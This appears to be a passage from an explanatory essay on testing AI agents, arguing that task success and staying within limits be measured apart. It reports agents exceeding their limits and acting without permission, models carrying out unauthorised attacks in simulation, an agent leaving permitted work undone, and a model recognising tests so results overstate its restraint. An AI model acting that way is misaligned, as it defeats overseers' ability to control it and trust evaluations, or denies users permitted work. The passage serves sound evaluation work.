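What the cases do establish is that doing a task well and staying within instructions are different things. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks:

| | Finished within limits | Finished by exceeding limits | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Agent B | 70 | 20 | 10 |

Agent B finished more tasks overall and more tasks within its limits. It also exceeded its limits in a fifth of its tasks, which neither count shows.

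Agent A's clean record may be misleading too. In the contest, OpenAI's earlier models also didn't post publicly, but only because they couldn't find a way past the restrictions and gave up. A test should therefore count attempts to exceed limits as well as successes, because a more capable model may succeed where earlier ones failed.

Zhang and colleagues recorded unauthorised actions separately from permitted work left undone. After the permission rules changed, 22 of 24 programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol acted without permission, while those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to leave permitted work undone. Under a single pass-or-fail score, both would have counted as the same failure, although the first calls for tighter limits and the second for looser ones.

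A more capable agent can also show more restraint. OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to Mint, the UK government's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation. Evaluators may therefore need to measure restraint separately from ability, and on several kinds of task.

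Even good measures depend on the agent behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than before of recognising tests. If an agent is more careful when it recognises a test, the results will overstate its restraint in use.
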